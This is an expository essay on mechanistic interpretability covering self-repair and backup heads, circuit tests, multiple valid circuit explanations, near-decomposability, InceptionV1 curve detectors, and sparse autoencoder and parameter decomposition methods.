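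Some of the restored amount came from later attention layers that increased their contribution. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less. Researchers call both self-repair, but in the second case no component takes over another's function. For example, suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and a later block subtracts 70% of that, or 1.4. Ablating the head also removes the block's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6, and the other 1.4 looks like repair.

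Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was partial and erratic, and on some tokens it more than made up for the lost effect. The final normalization step alone restored roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing one head's output tends to enlarge the rest. They also saw the "backup" heads copying names on ordinary text, so "backup" describes what these heads do on Wang and colleagues' prompts rather than a fixed function.

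More recent work suggests that much self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by turning a signal down gradually. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then set those neurons' signal to a strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed, and measured what later parts contributed to the verdict. A spare that switches on would contribute the same amount until the signal became weak enough, and then jump. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

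contribution = a + γλ

If a is 1 and γ is −2, the part opposes the verdict in the intact model (−1), contributes nothing when the signal is at half strength, and supports the verdict when the signal is gone (+1). Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in these models.

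Release from suppression may not fully explain backup behavior. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, and the net backup response grew. But when they removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input of selected backup heads, those heads did not compensate. In the full removals, they must have been responding to a change that reached them through other parts of the model.

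Parts of a network also often oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the residual stream, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the removed contribution. This could account for some self-repair, but not for the backup name movers in GPT-2, which was one of the two families without the effect.

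The difference matters for deciding what belongs to a mechanism, because a part that constantly opposes the name movers affects the output on every run, whereas a true spare contributes nothing until something fails.

### Finding a spare part

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, in the intact model, a backup component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never does anything. Their method therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In the invented example, head 2's effect grows from 0 to 3 after head 1 is removed.

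On their version of the name task, removing the three name movers changed a lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to choose which heads to remove first, so the method can find the backups for a known part but won't by itself reveal a part whose importance a backup has hidden.

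### Tests for whole circuits

Wang and colleagues knew that a circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour and still leave out half of the mechanism. They imagined a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. To catch such cases, they proposed a test of completeness. Let F be the average lead of the right name, M the model and C the circuit. For every set K of parts in the circuit, the gap

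|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the invented example, a circuit that omits only head 2 has a lead of 4, just as the model does. But if K is head 1, the circuit's lead falls to 1 while the model's stays at 4, so the gap is 3.

The companion test, minimality, checks whether each part makes a difference once some other set of parts is removed. Head 2 passes because it matters once head 1 is gone. Every head in the name circuit also passed, though some changed the lead by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to satisfy. A search for bad cases found a set whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, compared with the model's full lead of 3.56.

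In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned similar ideas into statistical tests. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model be about equally likely to outscore each other on a given prompt. Independence requires that the model's scores with the circuit removed be unrelated to the full model's scores. Minimality requires that every connection in the circuit matter more than connections on random paths added to it.

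| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits written into a model by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

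Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in GPT-2's name circuit and 50% of those in its year circuit with little effect. Removing the circuits themselves still left information about the task in the rest of the model. Even so, both circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, so the original researchers had identified real structure in the model.

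### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A circuit can change because the prompts change, but several circuits can also pass the same test on the same prompts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

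They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. One neuron can have two readings because its gate depends on which activations count as 1. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.3 counts as 1, and AND if only values above 0.7 do.

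They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. So the problem affects tests that intervene inside the network as well as tests of its outputs alone.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Some of this variety may be trivial, since adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit can give another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

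### Two circuits that barely overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. Its method learns an on-off switch for each connection. It rewards small subgraphs that can do the task alone and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. After finding one subgraph, the method searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

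On the name task, the search found two subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. With every other connection set to zero, each subgraph chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of their union. Across nine benchmark tasks, the overlap between such pairs ranged from 4.1% to 11%. In 20 searches on the name task, the subgraphs averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Without the penalty for overlap, they had 20 in common, so the penalty isn't the main reason the subgraphs differ.

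Chen and colleagues distinguish these subgraphs from backup heads because all the subgraphs are active when the model runs normally. But their results make it doubtful that each subgraph can support the task in the running model. Removing the first subgraph leaves 93% of the second one's connections, yet accuracy falls to 46%, which is about chance. The second subgraph either depends on the few connections it shares with the first or works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

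The smallest subgraph they found is 86.7% accurate and has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit. In this subgraph, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it must give every position equal weight. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head presumably lowers John's logit more. If so, the subgraph gets the right answer because of how often each name appears, which isn't how the head works in the intact model.

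Selecting a thousand connections out of 32,500 by gradient descent is itself a kind of training, and it may build a solution that the model doesn't use. This is a general weakness of testing a subgraph in isolation. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the variety among circuits comes from the search.

### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, who drew attention to the idea in 2001, distinguished it from redundancy, in which the spare is a copy of the original, as with a second kidney. The genetic code is degenerate because six different three-letter RNA sequences specify the amino acid leucine.

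The backup name movers are closer to degeneracy, because they differ from the name movers and from each other in what they normally do. This makes them less puzzling, since their usefulness on other texts can explain why training preserves them. There is no obvious reason for training to preserve an idle copy of a head that would matter only after an ablation that never happens in normal use.

Degeneracy is less helpful for understanding Chen and colleagues' subgraphs, which all belong to one model with one set of weights. Eve Marder and others have shown that crabs of one species can have quite different mixtures of ion channels in the neurons that control their stomachs and still produce much the same rhythm, but these differences are between animals. Each crab has one mixture, which a biologist can measure.

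### How many mechanisms are there?

One could count every sufficient set of parts as a mechanism. That would suit a researcher who only wants to predict or control the output and who, as Méloux and colleagues point out, may not need a unique explanation. But "the mechanism for XOR" would then no longer refer to a single thing, and a small network would have tens of thousands of mechanisms that attribute different computations to its neurons. The three-connection subgraph would also count as a mechanism for choosing names, even if the intact model never chooses them that way.

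Another option is to count the union as one mechanism with spare parts, as Wang and colleagues did when they included the backup heads in their circuit. This works well if the phenomenon is the model's ability to choose the right name even when damaged. If the phenomenon is what happens on an ordinary run, it conflicts with Kaiser's requirement that an entity take part in an activity at least once while the mechanism runs, because a true spare takes part in none. The union can also become too large to explain much. Each of Chen and colleagues' 20 subgraphs contains about 3% of the model's connections, but together they cover 23%, and further searches would probably add more.

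The remaining option is to tighten the criteria, and some evidence suggests this helps. When Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, and required circuits only to get the name right, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, this minimum overlap rose to 34%. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

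Stricter criteria take a lot of computation to apply, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets on which to test completeness. There may also be no small circuit that meets them, as the name circuit's failure on all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests suggests, and they may still not pick out a single explanation. But tightening the criteria is the best response to subgraphs that work only in isolation, because the aim is to explain what the intact model does. The remedy for backup heads is to list them separately and say which ablation activates them.

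## Decomposition, localization and near-decomposability

A researcher who lists a network's main attention heads separately from its backup heads has to assume that the network divides into parts with different jobs. Biologists make the same assumption about cells and brains, and it is sometimes false.

### Taking a system apart

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied how life scientists find mechanisms and described two strategies, decomposition and localization. Decomposition can be functional, such as dividing digestion into breaking food down and absorbing it, or structural, such as dividing the gut into stomach and intestines. Localization connects the two kinds of decomposition by assigning each operation to the part that performs it.

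The structural and functional decompositions may not match. A transformer's architecture already divides it into heads and MLP blocks, but these may not be the parts that perform the operations. A functional decomposition can also mislead, because one can usually divide a task in several ways. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses the example of James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A computer program for this job might measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate how far to move the valve. Watt's device has arms on a spindle that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage that closes the steam valve as they do. Each part has a job, but none of them compares or calculates anything. Similarly, someone who divided the name task by the rules of grammar would look in GPT-2 small for a head that finds the indirect object, and would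 miss the heads that find the repeated name.

Recomposition is the reverse of decomposition. Scientists put the parts back together, in a model or a physical copy, to see whether they produce the phenomenon. This can reveal mistakes that taking the system apart would not, such as a part they overlooked.

### Near-decomposability

Decomposition works best on systems that Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, called nearly decomposable. In such systems, the parts fall into groups, and interactions are much stronger within groups than between them. Simon's example was a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room reach the same temperature within hours, while temperature differences between rooms take days to disappear.

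A small linear system behaves the same way. It has two pairs of variables, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. At each step, every variable takes half its own old value, 0.4 of its partner's and 0.01 of each variable in the other pair. For x₁, this gives

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.01(y₁ + y₂)

Suppose x₁ starts at 10 and the others at 0.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Difference between pair totals |
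|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 4.102 | 4.002 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 7.744 |

The difference within a pair shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, because x₁′ − x₂′ = 0.1(x₁ − x₂). If X and Y are the pair totals, then X′ = 0.9X + 0.02Y and Y′ = 0.9Y + 0.02X, so the difference between the totals shrinks only to 0.88 of its size at each step. That difference takes about 36 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size, while the difference within a pair takes two.

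Simon concluded that in the short run each group in such a system behaves almost independently of the others, and that in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate, which in this example means through their total. A scientist can therefore study one pair alone and later represent the other pair by a single number.

Simon also argued that we should expect such systems in nature because complex things form much faster when they can be built from stable pieces. He compared this to opening a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind search takes about fifty billion billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to about 500. The argument applies poorly to neural networks, because backpropagation gives every weight its own signal whether or not the network has separable parts. Training can therefore adjust millions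 of interdependent weights together without first completing any one piece.

### Removing two parts at once

A forward pass doesn't settle down over many steps as the building does. Each layer has its own weights and runs once. Simon's idea needs restating for networks, and one way is to ask whether removing two parts together costs about as much as removing each separately. Let D be the fall in some measure of behaviour, such as a logit difference, when a researcher ablates a part. The interaction between parts a and b is then

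D(a and b) − D(a) − D(b)

The first row of this table is a new invented case, and the other two are invented cases from earlier sections.

| Parts removed | Cost of first | Cost of second | Cost of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads that add to a logit independently | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| The two heads of an induction circuit | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| A head and its backup | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

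If every pair in a network were like the first row, the network would be an aggregate. A nearly decomposable network would have large interactions, positive or negative, within certain groups and small ones between groups. If most pairs had large interactions, no grouping would divide the network into nearly independent parts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and its 10,296 pairs are few enough to test, though testing only pairs can miss a head that has two backups.

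Whether two heads interact depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose that B leads C by 6 logits and that two heads each contribute 2 logits to that lead. On the logit scale, the heads don't interact. But if B and C are the only candidates, removing one head lowers B's probability by 1.6 percentage points, while removing both lowers it by 11.7, nearly four times the sum of the separate effects. Logits are usually the better choice for this test because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

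### From aggregates to systems that resist division

Bechtel and Richardson arranged systems by how nearly decomposable they are. Aggregates, in which organization doesn't matter, are at one end. In the next kind of system, organization matters, but what each part does depends mainly on the part itself, so scientists can study the parts separately. In an integrated system, the parts influence each other so much that what each part does depends on the others. At the far end, scientists can't assign distinct operations to the parts.

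The biologist Richard Levins had drawn a similar distinction around 1970. According to Wimsatt, Levins contrasted aggregates and engineered systems with evolved ones, whose subsystems have developed together and may not be obviously separable. Wimsatt adds that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions. A trained network does not fit neatly into Levins's scheme, because engineers design its units but its weights develop together during training, much as the parts of an evolved system do.

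Scientists often discover where a system lies on this range by starting with a model that is too simple. In 1861 Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex, which Bechtel calls a simple localization. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas, a complex localization. Researchers then often find feedback between the areas and come to describe them as an integrated system. A transformer has no feedback within a single forward pass, so in this respect it is simpler than a brain.

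Bechtel denies that dense connections rule out decomposition. Researchers had identified 32 regions in the macaque visual system, with about 300 connections between them, roughly a third of the possible number. Different regions still seemed to process colour, shape and movement. Bechtel thinks parts need only be independent enough for scientists to say what each one does.

He made the same case for connectionist networks, as people then called neural networks. His main example was a 1991 system with three small networks and a fourth that chose which of them would respond. During training, the system learned to use one network to locate a letter and another to identify it. But the designers had supplied the separate networks, so the system learned only the division of labour.

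His other example concerns double dissociation. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, psychologists often infer that separate pathways support the two abilities. In 1996, researchers produced this pattern by damaging a single network for reading words, so the inference isn't safe. Bechtel replies that the pattern arose because different parts of that network did different things. If he is right, a double dissociation in a language model, such as separate damage to copying and recall, is evidence of some specialization but not of two isolated circuits.

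### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough early attempt to decompose a trained network was a study of how InceptionV1 detects curves. In a convolutional network like InceptionV1, each neuron responds to a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same neuron at every position. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out to study such networks neuron by neuron, as biologists study organisms.

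They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families according to what made them respond, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They relied mainly on feature visualization, in which software adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. In layer 3b, they found ten neurons that responded to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responded most strongly to a different orientation, and when the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next began.

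Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, then tested whether these neurons detect curves. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly it had fired. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. It fired weakly far more often, and many of the images that made it fire weakly seemed to contain no curve. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity when images were weighted by how strongly it fired. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labelling had missed. When they visualized what had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" images.

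A rival hypothesis was that the neuron detected particular curved objects, since many of the images that activated it most were of clocks. To test this, the researchers drew simple artificial curves. Some raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. But tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes changed the response a great deal, so the neuron detects curves less reliably than its name suggests.

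After these experiments established what the neurons respond to, the researchers localized the steps by reading the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in layer 3a to each full curve detector in layer 3b. When the two respond to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. At each point on the curve, an early detector therefore excites the later neuron if it detects a short piece running in the right direction. Early detectors for the opposite orientation suppress the later neuron through negative weights.

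In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve detectors' connections back to the image. The first stage consists of Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a given angle. They feed crude line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the full curve detectors. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works. This is largely because each family of neurons repeats one design at different angles, so researchers who understand one member mostly understand the others.

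### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The study ended with a recomposition, in which Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of a new network according to the team's account of the circuit, without copying the trained values. The researchers then showed both networks the same drawn curves, across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-made neurons responded much as the trained ones did, but tolerated changes in colour and texture less well.

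Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, regard this as a severe test, one that the account would probably have failed if it were false. This is a little generous, because a different method might have given similar responses to the same drawings. The rebuilt network does show that lines and short curves, combined in this way, are enough to detect curves. The account is convincing because the researchers had also found the same pattern of connections in the trained weights.

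The rebuilt circuit also lacks anything the account omits. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller connections whose role they didn't understand. The rebuilt circuit's poorer tolerance of colour and texture suggests that the short description omits some of what the trained circuit does.

### The claim that distributed networks defy decomposition

Kästner and Crook use the curve study to support a broader proposal. They think most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, matching separate methods to separate questions. For example, one method highlights which parts of an image influenced a classification. They argue that this strategy can't reveal how a system works as a whole or how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, so they want researchers to coordinate many methods to study a system's functional organization.

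Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP will classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced CLIP shows that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers explained the mistake when they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This is good evidence that looking inside a model helps, but weaker evidence that we need to understand the whole system, since finding one kind of neuron was enough.

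The main objection to their proposal is that neural networks are distributed. Many neurons contribute to each operation and each neuron contributes to many operations, so the network may have no parts with distinct functions. The philosopher Kathleen Creel raised a related doubt in 2020 about whether even a completely accurate map of a huge number of tiny parts would help anyone understand the system.

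Kästner and Crook answer the worry about size by pointing out that researchers look for patterns, which can cover many parameters and recur many times. The curve circuit is a good example. A list of its 50,000 weights would have been the kind of map that Creel doubted, but the families made the circuit intelligible. Kästner and Crook also think researchers can form new concepts where existing ones don't fit, as other scientists do.

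They answer the objection that networks are distributed by arguing that a component can be a circuit or a pattern spread over many neurons, not only a single neuron or a layer. They hold that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how decomposable a given network is only by trying to decompose it. They expect networks to be easier to decompose than brains, because researchers know all of a network's weights, can intervene on any part of it, and can design future networks to be easier to study.

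In *Getting over atomism* (2021), Daniel Burnston argues that critics of decomposition have refuted only atomism, the view that each part has a function one can state with little reference to the rest of the system. On his alternative, contextualism, a part's function can change with its context, and scientists can still decompose the system within each context. Contextualism suits attention heads better than atomism does, because some of the heads that serve as backups on Wang and colleagues' prompts copy names on ordinary text.

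Burnston's contextualism needs contexts that are few and that researchers can identify in advance. If an attention head has different functions on two recognizable kinds of text, a separate decomposition for each explains more than having none. But when the head's function changes with nearly every prompt, the decompositions become a list of cases that doesn't help researchers predict the next one.

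### How far the curve circuit supports the reply

The curve study refutes the strongest version of the objection, that no trained network has parts with distinct, intelligible jobs. InceptionV1 was trained only to label whole images, but it developed curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in several other vision models.

The curve circuit is much weaker evidence about networks in general, because Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly for convenience. Curves are easy to draw, and the detectors are only a few layers from the image, so the researchers could trace every connection back to the input. The circuit contains about 1% of InceptionV1's parameters. They expected to understand the family of detectors in a week and spent months on it, although they say the basics were clear at a glance.

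Other parts of the same network are harder to decompose. In a later layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an instance of superposition. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are 25 possible connections between meanings, which a researcher can't examine separately.

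Even the early layers were less tidy than the first study suggested. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to them and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps between the orientations the known neurons covered. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features. This fits Kästner and Crook's view that components need not be neurons, and shows that a better method can make a network look more decomposable.

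But that makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the reply. Decomposing a circuit shows that it was decomposable, but when researchers fail, a defender can always say that a better method would have worked. Allowing a component to be any pattern spread across the network makes the problem worse, because with enough freedom one can find a pattern for almost any operation. The removal test makes the claim partly testable, since it can show that proposed components interact as strongly with the rest of the network as with each other.

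Language models may also be harder to decompose than early vision. Convolution makes a network apply the same neuron at every position and limits each neuron's input to nearby pixels. A rotated curve is still a curve, so one design can serve a whole family of neurons, but text has no obvious equivalent of rotation. In a transformer, all the heads and MLP blocks share the residual stream, so the architecture does much less to keep the parts separate.

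## Evidence on whether trained networks come in components

A method for dividing a network into parts always returns some division. A clustering program told to find 12 groups of neurons will find 12, even if the weights are random. To show that they have found components rather than imposed them, researchers need a test that the network could have failed. They can scramble the network and check that the original divides better than the scrambled version. They can also repeat the method with a different random start, size or dataset and check whether it finds the same parts. The hardest test is to use the parts to predict the effect of an intervention that played no role in finding them.

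### Clusters in the weights

The earliest systematic studies looked only at the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of the connection between two points. A program then divided the neurons into clusters, and the researchers scored the division by its normalized cut:

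n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ. vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the cluster, which counts internal connections twice. Suppose two clusters each have internal connections of total strength 5, with connections of total strength 2 between them. Each volume is 12, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12, or about 0.33. If the strengths were instead 3 inside each cluster and 6 between them, the n-cut would be 1. A low n-cut therefore means something close to Simon's near-decomposability, though it measures connections and not what passes along them.

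Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters, so the score could range from 0 to 12. Simple image classifiers scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training and usually lower afterwards. But uneven weights alone can lower the score, so the researchers also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and scored the shuffled networks.

VGG-16 networks that the researchers trained on small images were typically no more clusterable than their shuffles, except for some trained with both dropout and pruning, which deletes small weights. Larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. The researchers also had networks add the labels of two images placed side by side. The networks exceeded their shuffles by more in this task than when both images showed the same class, as one would expect if the network processed the two halves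 separately before combining them.

The differences were real but modest. An earlier report of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Clusters of weights might also lack distinct functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. They measured how much accuracy fell when they removed each group, and how consistently its neurons responded to the same features of an image. The clusters were important to accuracy more often than chance would predict, but not always more important than the random groups on average. Their neurons were reliably more consistent than those in the random groups, except when the researchers measured consistency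 by image class.

These studies give weak support for components in image classifiers and little evidence about language models. They also rest on the assumption that a component is a set of neurons. If a network separates two computations along directions that involve all its neurons, clustering the neurons can't reveal the separation.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested that possibility in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They looked for two subspaces, or groups of directions, whose removal would produce a double dissociation between two functions. They searched for these subspaces by sorting the neurons into groups, rotating the axes, or applying a more general linear transformation.

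Saha and colleagues got their clearest results from small recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored each division by how much the damage impaired the intended task and how little it impaired the other.

| Division | Networks using softplus | Networks using tanh |
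|---|---|---|
| Neurons grouped by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are two nonlinear functions that a network's neurons can apply. In the tanh networks, even a search for the best grouping of neurons reached only 0.08. Someone who studied single neurons would wrongly conclude that these networks have no separate parts for the two tasks.

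The researchers had trained each subspace to contain enough information for its own task but had not trained it to be dispensable for the other, so the ablation was a fair test. But they chose the two tasks in advance, and the tasks had nothing in common. The result therefore shows that the network can be divided between those tasks, but not that a researcher who started without them would arrive at the same division. For language models, the researchers mainly checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its grammar in one subspace and its meaning in the other. This tests whether the two kinds of information are separable, but doesn't show that the model computes them separately.

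### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of functions in advance, but the directions they find depend on how many the researcher allows. Bricken and colleagues found one direction for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger autoencoder, that direction split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If features were components that existed independently of the autoencoder, one might expect a larger autoencoder to add new ones and leave the old ones unchanged.

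Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the directions found by sparse autoencoders could be canonical, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 directions each, and added directions from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some of the added directions improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so it had been missing information and wasn't complete. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured.

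Leask and colleagues tested whether directions were atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A direction for Einstein broke down into several others, including directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. The larger autoencoder had apparently combined simpler features as well as dividing broad ones.

The sparsity penalty encourages autoencoders to learn combinations of features as single directions. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions of length 1, both active at strength 1. For a blue square, an autoencoder with those two directions has a penalty of 2λ. One with a single direction for blue squares has one active entry, of strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, nine combined directions therefore give a lower penalty on each input than the six basic ones, although they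 carry no extra information. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a related condition, that training keeps features stable if turning one off leaves the others free to vary as before. A broad feature and a specific case of it don't meet this condition, since the specific one can't be on when the broad one is off.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a different error, called hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few directions merges features that tend to occur together. The paper also reports evidence that many commonly used autoencoders allow too few directions to be active at once.

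### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an account of how a model could have a fixed set of features and still show splitting, which had looked like strong evidence against such a set. They assume that a model's representation of any text is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M. Under further assumptions, they prove that no other list can describe every text exactly with fewer than K features at a time, and that a shorter list would need at least 2K features for some texts.

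The nine combined directions can represent a blue square with one active feature, where the basic ones need two. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the theorem requires the strengths of the features to vary independently. If some squares are strongly blue and others faintly blue, a single direction can't represent them all exactly. The theorem also requires every combination of K features to occur, which is a strong assumption about real text.

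Peng and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a small autoencoder recovers the most common features on the list and a larger one adds to them. They tested the resulting predictions on two models that convert text into vectors for uses such as search, training autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions. About 70% of the features found by an autoencoder with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger one. When two autoencoders were trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

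The most telling prediction was that a broad feature lost through splitting would reappear in a still larger autoencoder, alongside its more specific versions. The usual account of splitting gives no reason to expect this, but Peng and colleagues found cases of it in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species.

This is good evidence that some features don't depend on the size of the autoencoder, but weaker evidence that those features are components. All the autoencoders shared an objective, so their agreement has the weakness that Wimsatt saw in IQ tests, and even then about 30% of the features didn't persist. The models also produce a single vector for a whole text, and the study examines what that vector contains, not which parts of the network computed it.

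### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for components in a network's weights, which do the computing. It splits them into simple pieces, only a few of which the network needs at a time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the method developed. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used pieces that each spanned the whole network, so every piece took as much memory as the network itself. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced them with pieces of the form uvᵀ, each within one weight matrix, and tested which ones mattered by ablating them at random. Both versions worked mainly on toy models.

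Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their collaborators, applied a third version to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call it adversarial parameter decomposition because it looks for the ablations that do the most damage. The model had four layers, six attention heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token.

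Training pushes the pieces towards four properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The pieces add up to the original weights |
| Minimality | As few pieces as possible matter on any one input |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The pieces that matter give the right output, whichever of the others are also present |
| Simplicity | Each piece does as little as possible |

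A remainder term makes the first property hold exactly, and training keeps that term small. For the second property, an additional network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Removing a piece with g = 0 doesn't change the output, while removing any part of a piece with g = 1 does.

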